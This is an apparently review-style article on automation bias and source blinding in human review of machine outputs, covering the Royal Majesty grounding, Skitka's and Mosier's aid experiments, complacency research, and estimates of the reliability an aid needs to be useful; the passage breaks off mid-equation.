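# Automation bias in human review of machine outputs, and blinding reviewers to the source

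## Automation bias and source blinding: the basic ideas

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with a machine to rely on its output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, which leads them to adopt its errors. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits named and measured it in the 1990s. Later researchers have looked for it in doctors, annotators and others who check the output of AI systems. Source blinding is a precaution in which whoever runs an evaluation hides from the raters which system or person made each piece of work. Both subjects concern what a reviewer knows about a machine before judging, but they involve different mistakes, and a remedy for one mistake can leave the other uncorrected.

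### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next evening it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought they were. The accident injured nobody and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes in detail what each officer looked at and what he ignored.

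About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated, for reasons investigators could not establish. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, compass heading and speed. These estimates drift from the true position unless someone corrects for wind and current. The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, and with the letters DR and SOL on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated positions, and the map on the officers'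 radar screen kept showing the ship on its planned track, while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for more than 34 hours by the NTSB's count.

The bridge did have checks. The officers plotted a position on the paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart would have matched the screen however far the ship drifted. An alarm on the autopilot had the same flaw. It sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres, but after the cable failed both came from the same compass and speed readings. The obvious independent source was Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land, which showed the correct position where the ship grounded. The second officer did not consult it because he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified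 that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 17 miles a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that nobody on the voyage was deliberately cross-checking.

The bridge officers also had signs that the ship was off course. In the early evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not confirm it by eye because of the glare, but took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck well to the west. His successor on watch never found the next buoy, but told the master that he had seen it because, as he later explained, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported a yellow light, several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The successor acknowledged each report but did nothing.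 The ship grounded at 22:25.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first and described them as in effect "sailing the map display". It also listed the cruise line's poor training, defects in the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. This range of causes calls for some caution about the case. No sister ship made the same passage without automation, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to the officers' habits of mind and how much to a one-second alarm in another room. The second officer had also been standing watch alone on this ship for less than three weeks. The accident is good evidence that several people in succession can go along with a machine's error despite growing evidence against it, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect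 and identify its causes.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center, was published in 1997, the same year as the NTSB report. It provides a vocabulary for such failures, using four terms to classify how people deal with automation.

*Use* means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk can all influence that choice, but Parasuraman and Riley thought use was hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

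*Misuse* is overreliance, which can mean failing to monitor the machine or making biased decisions with its help. How well people monitor depends, among other things, on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuous its status indicators are. The Royal Majesty fits this description closely, because its GPS had worked well for three and a half years and the indicators that it had stopped working were a few small letters.

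*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. False alarms commonly cause it, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a fault is present in 10 of 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches all 10 but also sounds in 5 per cent of the healthy cases. About 500 of its 510 or so alarms will be false, so an operator who learns to ignore it will be right about 98 per cent of the times it sounds. A designer can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss some real faults. The right balance depends on the base rate.

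*Abuse* differs from misuse and disuse in that designers and managers are responsible for it. It means automating a function, or introducing the automation at work, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and the ship is a fair illustration here too. Its designers and installers had turned the watch officer into a monitor, but they put the instruments he needed for monitoring in a different part of the bridge and didn't connect a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm.

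*Humans and Automation* reviews and analyzes existing theoretical and empirical work. It reports no new experiment to measure how much each factor contributes, so its claims about causes are only as strong as the studies it draws on. Its scheme remains useful because it treats too much reliance and too little as related failures in how people work with machines. A manager who tries to correct one by simply telling staff to trust the machine more, or less, is likely to cause the other.

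### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Misuse covers both an officer who never glances at the GPS receiver and one who hears the lookout report breaking water and prefers the map. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists working on cockpit automation, named a narrower idea, automation bias. In a 1996 book chapter, which the NTSB cited in its analysis of the grounding, they defined it as the use of automated cues as a shortcut that replaces vigilant seeking and processing of information. By this definition, a person who reads the machine's output, looks at the other evidence and then sides with the machine may still be wrong but doesn't show automation bias, because they used the output as one piece of information among several.

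An *aid* here means any machine that alerts, recommends or drafts for a person who makes the final decision. Examples include a spelling checker, a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and a chatbot that drafts a reply to a customer.

*Complacency* is monitoring a machine less than is needed to catch its failures, usually while busy with other tasks. It concerns where a person's attention goes over time, whereas automation bias concerns how a person reaches a particular judgement. The officers' failure for hours to notice the letters DR looks like complacency. The second officer relied on the GPS to report a buoy he had not seen, which looks like both automation bias and dishonesty to the master. In practice the two occur together, since someone who has stopped monitoring has little other information to check the aid's output against. Complacency does not require a heavy workload.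 The operating manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot warned that operators with little to do may fail to monitor it.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on things like workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided. A clerk who distrusts a fraud detector may still accept all its verdicts because the queue is long, and a pilot who trusts an autopilot may leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort. High trust is not a fault in itself. Lee and See called it overtrust only when it exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust when it falls short. So a questionnaire about reviewers' trust in an AI system does not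 measure automation bias, and low scores on it do not show that the reviewers are checking the system's outputs.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Skitka called them omission and commission errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments that compared people working with and without an aid. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer types "form" for "from", the spelling checker does not underline it, and the writer sends the letter with the mistake in it. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice from the aid although other available information contradicts it. For example, a driver follows a satnav instruction to turn left past a no-entry sign in full view. Skitka's wording allows for two explanations of a commission error, which look the same from outside: the driver may never have looked for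 a sign, or may have seen it and assumed that the satnav was right.

The natural defence against both errors is *verification*, which means checking the aid's output against independent information before accepting it. Independence is the hard requirement to meet. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty took effort and left a record, but they verified nothing because they were based only on the output they were supposed to test. A reviewer makes much the same mistake by rereading a language model's summary for plausibility without opening the source document.

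### Measuring reliance

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from two findings that were already familiar, that operators often rely on aids too much and that they often use them too little. Describing a reviewer therefore takes two numbers. *Over-reliance* is the share of the aid's wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. *Under-reliance* is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Most confusion about these numbers arises because they have different denominators.

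Suppose two imaginary reviewers each review the same 100 yes-or-no answers from an aid, 90 of them right and 10 wrong.

| | Of 90 right outputs | Of 10 wrong outputs | Agreement with the aid | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | accepts 90, rejects 0 | accepts 0, rejects 10 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewer B | accepts 81, rejects 9 | accepts 9, rejects 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

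Both reviewers agree with the aid in 90 of 100 cases. Reviewer A makes no errors. Reviewer B accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so B's decisions carry no information about which outputs are right, and rejecting one output in ten at random would do as well on average. Because the answers are yes or no, rejecting one means choosing the other, and B makes 82 correct decisions, compared with 90 for the aid alone.

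The arithmetic is general. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate, then

agreement = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*.

Even when *p* is known, this equation has two unknowns, so many combinations of *O* and *U* give the same agreement figure. The figure also becomes less informative as the aid improves. When an aid is right 99 per cent of the time and a reviewer never rejects a right output, agreement is 99 per cent if the reviewer catches every error and 100 per cent if the reviewer catches none. If a company reports that its staff approve 99 per cent of an AI system's recommendations, that figure is not evidence that the system is good or that the staff are checking it.

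The two rates can't be computed without knowing which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work often nobody knows. There may also be too few wrong outputs to give a meaningful percentage, since a batch of 100 from the 99 per cent aid contains only about one. Experimenters therefore usually plant known errors, as Skitka did.

A high over-reliance rate does not prove automation bias, because reviewers would have got some of the same cases wrong without the aid. If reviewers accept 60 per cent of an aid's errors, and people without the aid make the same mistakes in 55 per cent of those cases, the aid can account for only a small part of the errors. Studies that don't include a comparison with unaided work are therefore much weaker evidence for a bias.

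### Deciding a case and rating outputs

So far, the reviewer has always had a case to decide, such as a ship's position, an X-ray or a customer's refund. The aid offers an answer, and the danger is that the reviewer accepts it instead of forming their own. General-purpose AI has put many people in this position, at least casually. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and any of them who wonders whether to act on an answer is reviewing an aid's output.

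Other evaluators rate outputs from several sources, with no machine recommending a score. A laboratory may want to know whether its new model writes better explanations than the old one, or a hospital whether patients get clearer letters from a program than from its doctors. The risk here comes from the *source label*, which is whatever the evaluator is told about who or what made an output. The *label effect* is the change in rating that the label causes while the content stays the same. If readers give a letter 4.2 out of 5 when they think a doctor wrote it, and comparable readers give the identical letter 3.7 when they think a program did, the label effect is half a point. The label effect can raise or lower the machine's ratings, whereas automation bias is defined by reliance on the machine.

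*Source blinding* hides from evaluators which system, person or experimental condition produced an output, so that they rate only the content. *Verdict hiding* hides the machine's answer or score from a reviewer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, which keeps that judgement independent. Source blinding cannot do this if the reviewer can still see the answer.

Removing the maker's name from the Royal Majesty's navigation display, or even disguising that a computer had drawn the map, would have left the officers looking at the same wrong position. Requiring them to work out a position from Loran-C and the visible buoys before looking at the map would have given them something to compare it with. In the hospital's evaluation of letters, by contrast, there is no verdict to hide, but the source label can distort the score.

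Some jobs are open to both automation bias and the label effect. For example, an evaluator may rate answers from two chatbots while an automated grader shows its own score for each one. Removing the chatbots' names would deal only with the label effect, and hiding the grader's score would only stop the evaluator from copying it. Source blinding can also fail unnoticed if evaluators recognise a system's style. To check for this, researchers sometimes use a *guess test*, in which they ask the blinded evaluators to guess the source of each output and compare the guesses with the truth.

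## What the first experiments found with students and pilots

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave half of a group of students an automated aid in a laboratory and had the other half do the same task without it. Nobody could make a similar comparison between the officers of the Royal Majesty and a crew that sailed the same route without GPS. Skitka described the experiment in more detail in her report to NASA.

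### The simulated flights

Eighty undergraduates, one at a time, each flew eight simulated flights on a personal computer, using NASA software that imitates some of the work of flying an airliner. In one quarter of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and took the most attention. Another quarter showed a map on which a small square crept from left to right. Whenever the square touched a red or blue triangle, the student had to press the matching button, as if radioing a position to the ground. A third quarter held gauges whose pointers sometimes moved into a red zone. The student then had ten seconds to press the right button before the pointer reset itself.

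The last quarter was reserved for the aid, which half of the students had. When an event occurred, the aid displayed a message and recommended a response. The other students were not told about it.

Each flight lasted 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and the eight flights together contained 100 events, or one every 40 seconds on average. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six events it displayed nothing, so students could make omission errors. On the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, so students could make commission errors.

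The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but told them that the other instruments were always accurate. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, which interviewed Skitka about the study, the unaided students were also told that their gauges were 100 per cent reliable. An aided student who noticed a conflict between a message and a gauge therefore had no reason to doubt the gauge, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers had no guarantee that any of their instruments was accurate.

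### Errors and total scores

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the 39 students in that analysis, 38 followed at least one wrong directive, including nine who followed five and another nine who followed all six.

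The aid nevertheless raised the total score. The table gives the average number of correct responses in each group. Skitka reported the totals and the scores on the 88 ordinary events. The other entries come from her error counts or from subtraction.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
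| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

One figure in the table differs from Skitka's discussion, which put the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events at 65 per cent. But 2.44 misses out of six leave 3.56 correct responses, or 59 per cent. The totals support the lower figure, because 83.03, 3.56 and 2.08 add up to 88.67. Aviation Today's account of the published paper also matches it, with an error rate of 41 per cent on these events. That account gave 65 per cent as the error rate on the wrong directives, so the 65 per cent in the NASA report is probably that number in the wrong place.

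If silence counts as one of the aid's outputs, the aided students went along with 6.36 of its 12 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 53 per cent. Their under-reliance rate was at most 6 per cent, since they failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and some of those failures were probably slips. The unaided students went wrong on only about 1 per cent of the 12 critical events, so nearly all of the over-reliance is due to the aid. This comparison means little for the wrong directives, as Skitka pointed out, because the unaided students received no directives to follow. The comparison on the six unflagged events does test whether the aid made people less watchful, and there the difference is large.

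With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 critical ones, where the aid failed, for a net gain of 5. In the abstract of their published paper, Skitka and colleagues wrote that the unaided participants had "out-performed" those with an aid on a monitoring task. This is true of the critical events but not of all 100 together. A reader who knew only the abstract could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether to install the aid.

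Still, the students barely improved on the aid's own accuracy. The aid was right on 88 events out of 100, so a person who always obeyed it would have scored about 88, and the aided students scored 88.67. If they had been as vigilant as the unaided group on the 12 critical events and used the aid's help on the rest, they would have scored about 95. That vigilance would have added about seven points to the aid's score, and the students lost about six of them by failing to catch its mistakes.

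Skitka found no sign that the aid freed attention for other work, though designers often hope for this benefit. The two groups did not differ significantly at keeping the circle centred, and they rated the session equally difficult and reported equal effort.

### How unreliable the aid could have been

The same numbers give a rough answer to a practical question, which is how often an aid can fail before people would do better without it. The aided students were right on 94.4 per cent of events when the aid was right and on 47.0 per cent when it was wrong. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, their expected accuracy in per cent is

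accuracy = 94.4(1 − *f*) + 47.0*f*.

With the actual failure rate of 12 per cent, this gives 88.7. It falls to the unaided group's 83.7 when

*f* = (94.4 − 83.7) / (94.4 − 47.0) ≈ 0.23.

The aid would therefore have stopped raising the total score if it had failed on about 23 per cent of events, nearly twice as many as it did.

This assumes that the students would have treated a worse aid the same way, which is doubtful. People who kept noticing the aid's mistakes might check it more often, so it could make more mistakes before it did net harm. They might also start to ignore its correct messages and lose the benefit.

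The calculation also weights every event equally. In the experiment each mistake was one wrong or missing button press, but in a cockpit a missed fire matters more than a late radio call. The aid prevented 11.18 mistakes on ordinary events and caused 6.19 on critical ones. If a mistake on a critical event is more than about 1.8 times as serious as one on an ordinary event, this aid did more harm than good even at its actual failure rate. Whoever decides whether to install an aid has to estimate that ratio without help from the experiment.

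Another problem is that the critical events were unusually easy. Without an aid, students were right on about 99 per cent of the 12 critical events but only 82 per cent of the other 88. Scoring may explain part of this gap. On the six unflagged events, Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. On at least some of the wrong-directive events, the right response for an unaided student may have been to do nothing. In a later experiment with the same task, for example, one kind of wrong directive reported that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not.

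This affects the break-even point, because the unaided score of 83.7 is an average over easy and hard events. If a worse aid failed on more events as easy as the original 12, with correspondingly fewer of the others, the unaided score would rise along with the failure rate. The two groups would then score the same when the aid failed on about 20 per cent of events. The difference between 20 and 23 per cent is small, and both figures come from this task and these students, so neither is a general limit for automation.

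The events were easy to see, which also affects the main finding. Unaided people would probably miss more than 3 per cent if the events were harder to see, leaving less room for an aid to make things worse. But the aided students missed two in five of the events that nearly everyone else noticed. Poor eyesight or a badly designed gauge can't explain that, because both groups had the same gauges.

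### Following an aid they underrated

When Skitka questioned the students afterwards, they underestimated how reliable the aid had been, so overrating it does not seem to explain these errors. The aid flagged 94 per cent of events, but the students estimated about 81 per cent. They put the accuracy of its directives at about 82 per cent, when the true figure was again 94. Three of the 40 aided students described the aid as 100 per cent reliable, but the same three gave estimates above zero for how often it had failed.

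As a group, these students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, so they were not overtrusting in Lee and See's terms. Teaching them the aid's true accuracy would have raised their opinion of it and might well have made them check it less.

The students' behaviour is partly defensible. An aid that is right 82 per cent of the time is about as good as the unaided students were on ordinary events. The gauges were always right, but students busy with a joystick could not read them perfectly, and checking them constantly took attention. It was therefore sensible to leave some of the watching to the aid, and the total score supports this. The defence is stronger for omissions than for commissions. To catch an unflagged event, a student had to keep scanning the whole screen, but after a wrong directive the student knew where to look and could have rejected it with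 one glance.

Differences between individual students do not settle how much these opinions mattered. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), as one would expect. In the text, she reports the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. She seems to have read a high estimate of failures as a high estimate of reliability. The table is more likely to be correct, but the correlations come from 39 people who answered after the session, and some of them may have rated the aid by how often they had already noticed it being wrong.

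### Repeating the student experiment

Skitka ran the same task again with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, mainly to test whether a partner or better instructions would reduce the errors. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, or 31 and 54 per cent. Both averages were lower than in the first experiment, but part of the drop in commission errors came from the new instructions. Students who received the usual instructions made 3.84 commission errors, almost the same as the original 3.92.

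That supports the commission result. It is weaker support for the claim that the aid caused the omissions, because the second experiment had no unaided group for comparison. The same laboratory also ran both experiments with the same software, so any peculiarity of the task would appear in both.

The students were not much like people who watch machines for a living. They took part for course credit, practised for ten minutes, and risked nothing by pressing the wrong button. The aid was also much less reliable than most equipment people depend on, failing 12 times in about 67 minutes. Such frequent failures gave the students many opportunities to learn to check it, so the study may understate how readily people follow a machine that almost never fails, though it certainly overstates how often they would have the chance to make an error by following one.

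### Pilots and electronic checklists

Professional pilots have training, experience and a strong interest in not shutting down a healthy engine. Mosier began testing them several years before the student experiment. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied crews in a simulation that involved an engine shutdown. They compared the traditional paper checklist with two electronic ones, and crews working from a checklist with crews working from memory.

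An electronic checklist has an advantage over paper because it can keep track of skipped steps. But it may also show the state of the aircraft's systems, so that the crew read the checklist instead of looking at the systems themselves. Mosier and colleagues concluded that both this kind of checklist and carrying out the steps from memory discourage crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. A well-rehearsed habit can apparently replace looking at the evidence much as a machine can, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general weakness of routine work.

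This study is usually cited as finding that 75 per cent of crews with an auto-sensing checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with a paper one. Aviation Today printed the same percentages without naming the study, but wrote only that the crews shut down "an engine", which is sometimes the correct response. The percentages could come from as few as four crews in each group, so they may be imprecise. The comparison with paper still gives some idea of what crews do without the electronic aid.

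### The false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At certain points the automation failed without any alert, and the pilots had to notice the failure themselves. Their omission rate is usually given as 55 per cent, higher than the students' rate of 41 per cent.

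The two percentages are not really comparable, because the pilots had different events to notice, in a far more realistic simulation, and the study of pilots had no group flying without the automation. Pilots might have missed some of the events even without it. The 55 per cent figure is good evidence that experience does not make people immune to omission errors, but it cannot show how many of those errors the automation caused.

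The commission error in this study was shutting down an engine because of a false fire message on the alerting display. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but had not applied it when they shut the engine down. They also did not share the view that a burning engine is so dangerous that it is better to shut down a healthy one than to wait. The result is weaker evidence on whether computerised warnings are worse than older ones, since an old-fashioned fire bell that rang for no reason might have had the same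 effect.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that some pilots also "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire, none of which had been present, and used them to justify shutting down the engine. She and her colleagues found the same false memories in a study of airline crews published in 2001. Mosier called the phenomenon "phantom memory" and attributed it to people's tendency to see what they expect to see, which experience can strengthen. A pilot who has learned that fires come with a particular set of signs may fill in the whole set after seeing one of them.

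A pilot may have formed the memory during the flight, by glancing at the other indicators and misreading them, or afterward, by supplying the missing evidence while explaining the decision, without ever having looked. It is impossible to tell which happened from the pilots' reports. But the reports do show that asking people whether they checked a machine's output is unreliable, because they may sincerely describe a check that never took place. In the student experiment, the computer recorded every button press, so the researchers did not have to rely on the students' recollections.

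### Accurate and inaccurate advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, measured both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice against pilots with no aid, which none of the pilot studies above did. In their experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft ran into icing. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and the pilot has to respond correctly within a short time.

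Nine pilots flew without an aid. Nine had a *status display*, which shows the condition of the aircraft but leaves the pilot to decide what to do, and nine had a *command display*, which shows what action to take. Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the information was accurate from one approach to another, so each aided pilot received both accurate and inaccurate information.

Pilots with either display handled the icing better than the unaided group when the information was accurate, and worse than that group when it was inaccurate. Skitka and colleagues found the same pattern with students. The pilot study, by other researchers using trained pilots and a different task, is not an exact replication, but it makes the student result much harder to blame on bored undergraduates or one piece of software.

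The comparison with unaided flying calls for some caution because it compares nine pilots with nine others. Each pilot flew twenty approaches, which gives plenty of data about that pilot, but two or three unusually good pilots in the unaided group could still shift the result noticeably. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate information is more reliable because the same pilots flew with both.

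Inaccurate information did the most damage when it came as a command, so Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. It was also especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar and pilots had little experience to compare with the display. The students' aid had issued commands as well as announcing events, so some of their 3.92 commission errors may have come from the form of the messages. If a message had only named a gauge, the student would have had to decide which button to press, and perhaps would have looked at the gauge first.

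## How attention moves away from a reliable machine

The students in Skitka's study could have caught many of the aid's wrong directives with one glance at a gauge, but the circle drifted whenever they looked away from it. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention among them, and checking a task that a machine handles well rarely turns up a problem. After enough checks that find nothing, people check less often, which can happen without their deciding to.

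A simple model shows why this can be harmless for a while and then do a lot of damage. Suppose a fault stays on the screen for *D* seconds and a person looks at the gauge every *T* seconds. If every look at a fault reveals it, the chance of catching the fault is

chance = *D*/*T*, or 1 if *T* is shorter than *D*.

The students' gauges showed a fault for ten seconds. Looking every five or ten seconds would catch every fault, but looking every 30 seconds would catch only one in three. Someone who goes from looking every five seconds to every ten gains time for other work and still misses no faults, so they have no reason to stop lengthening the interval.

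### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They ran two experiments with 40 people in all, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, participants completed four 30-minute sessions in which they steered with a joystick and managed the fuel supply by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

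The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. It stayed at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent for some participants and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant routine detected 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 per cent for those with the varying routine. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

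Over the four sessions, the varying routine spent equal time at each reliability level, so its average reliability lay midway between those of the two constant routines. The large difference in detection therefore came from consistency, not the overall failure rate. A routine whose reliability keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking it. The result suggests that a machine's steadiness can make people less watchful even when the machine isn't especially good.

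In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants detected nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. The same kind of failure was evidently easy to see when people had nothing else to do. The misses therefore depended on competition from other work, and it is hard to blame them on the display or on a general unwillingness to check a machine.

The 33 per cent figure does not measure how much worse the routine made people, because no comparable group did all three tasks without automation. Skitka's unaided students provide a partial comparison. They noticed 97 per cent of the events that the aid left unflagged, while also using a joystick. Neville Moray, another researcher on monitoring, raised a different objection, that a person can look as often as is sensible and still miss a failure.

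### One failure in a session

Even the better of the two constant routines missed one malfunction in eight, which is a terrible record for aircraft equipment. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a session. About half of the participants who were busy with other tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed when it came late in the session than when it came early. The percentage is rough because each person faced only one failure, but many clearly missed it.

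Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also used a single failure, over three sessions in which people flew manually and monitored several aircraft displays. They found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, so Skitka's experiment may have understated the problem because its failures were frequent.

### An early experiment that found almost nothing

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency four years before Parasuraman's experiments and mostly failed to find it. In their study, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen that always showed 16 aircraft. For two hours, they had to spot pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, and any aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs, which stood for a broken transmitter.

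Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message when two aircraft were at the same altitude. The experimenters warned them that it would miss a few such pairs. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs that each student faced, one midway through the first half hour and one near the end.

| Conflict the aid missed | | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Students who detected it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
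| | Average time | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Second | Students who detected it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| | Average time | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to notice the first conflict, a statistically significant difference. The difference for the second conflict was not significant. The gap closed because the unaided students had slowed down by nearly ten seconds after two hours of searching. The aided students were only about two seconds faster the second time, which is little evidence that the first failure taught them to watch more closely.

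The layout of the task probably explains much of the null result. The students had to keep reading the altitude figures to find the Xs, and the same figures would show them a conflict that the aid had missed. The aid did not direct their attention anywhere else. This fits Parasuraman's second experiment, in which people with only one task monitored well.

The groups were also small. Five of 20 aided students missed the second conflict, compared with four of 20 unaided ones. By a standard approximation, this result is compatible with any effect of the aid from about 20 percentage points fewer misses to about 30 more. Thackray and Touchstone correctly reported that the data did not support their hypothesis, but the data do not refute it.

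### What eye movements reveal

The claim that people look at the machine's task less often has so far rested on what they missed. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, recorded where experienced air traffic controllers looked as they worked with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable. However, they were more likely to detect a particular conflict without the aid than with an aid that failed to point it out.

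The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. This is the most direct support for the attentional explanation, and it comes from professionals doing a version of their own job. However, the experimenters did not control eye movements, so overload or tiredness could have made some controllers both look at the radar less and miss more of what was on it.

Where people look is only part of the problem, so a designer can't solve it just by moving the automated task to where they already look. In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the monitoring display over the steering display, so that participants could not watch one without having the other in view. Participants still missed the automation's failures.

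The simple model at the start of the section therefore overestimates how often people notice faults, because it assumes that every look at a fault reveals it. Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice something in plain sight while attending to something else. Li, in a thesis on detection failures in air traffic control, notes that measuring whether someone's eyes rested on a target is not enough, since a person can look at it without becoming aware of it. Similarly, software that records whether a reviewer opened a document or scrolled to the end can show that they did not look, but not that they took anything in.

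### Practice, expertise and trust

More practice has not worked well as a remedy. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice cannot overcome it. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system.

Air traffic controllers learn from experience what a conflict looks like, which should help them recognise one. But after hours with a reliable aid, they also learn that looking for conflicts is usually a waste of time. Their skill at recognising conflicts does not offset this, because they have to look at a conflict to recognise it.

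Asking people how much they trust the machine does not identify the poor monitors either. Researchers have found only a weak link between stated trust and monitoring. This fits Skitka's students, who followed an aid even though they underrated it.

People's reports on their own attention are not much better. Thackray and Touchstone asked their students to rate how attentive, bored and tired they were, and how much effort the task took. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, although the aided students had taken twice as long to notice the first missed conflict.

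### The 70 per cent estimate

An aid can cause people to miss its failures and still improve their total score, as it did in Skitka's experiment. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, tried to estimate how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and gave each a score, which was positive if people did significantly better with the aid and negative if they did significantly worse. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability, and it crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability.

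People often quote that number without its uncertainty. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, give the 95 per cent confidence interval as 63 to 77 per cent. Parasuraman and Manzey give the uncertainty as plus or minus 14 points, which would make the range twice as wide. Since 63 to 77 is 14 points wide, one of the two figures may come from confusing the interval's full width with half of it.

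Rein and colleagues also redid the analysis with a better measure. A score based on statistical significance depends on how many people took part, so they used the effect size *d*, which is the difference between the average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they obtained

*d* = 7.11*r* − 4.64,

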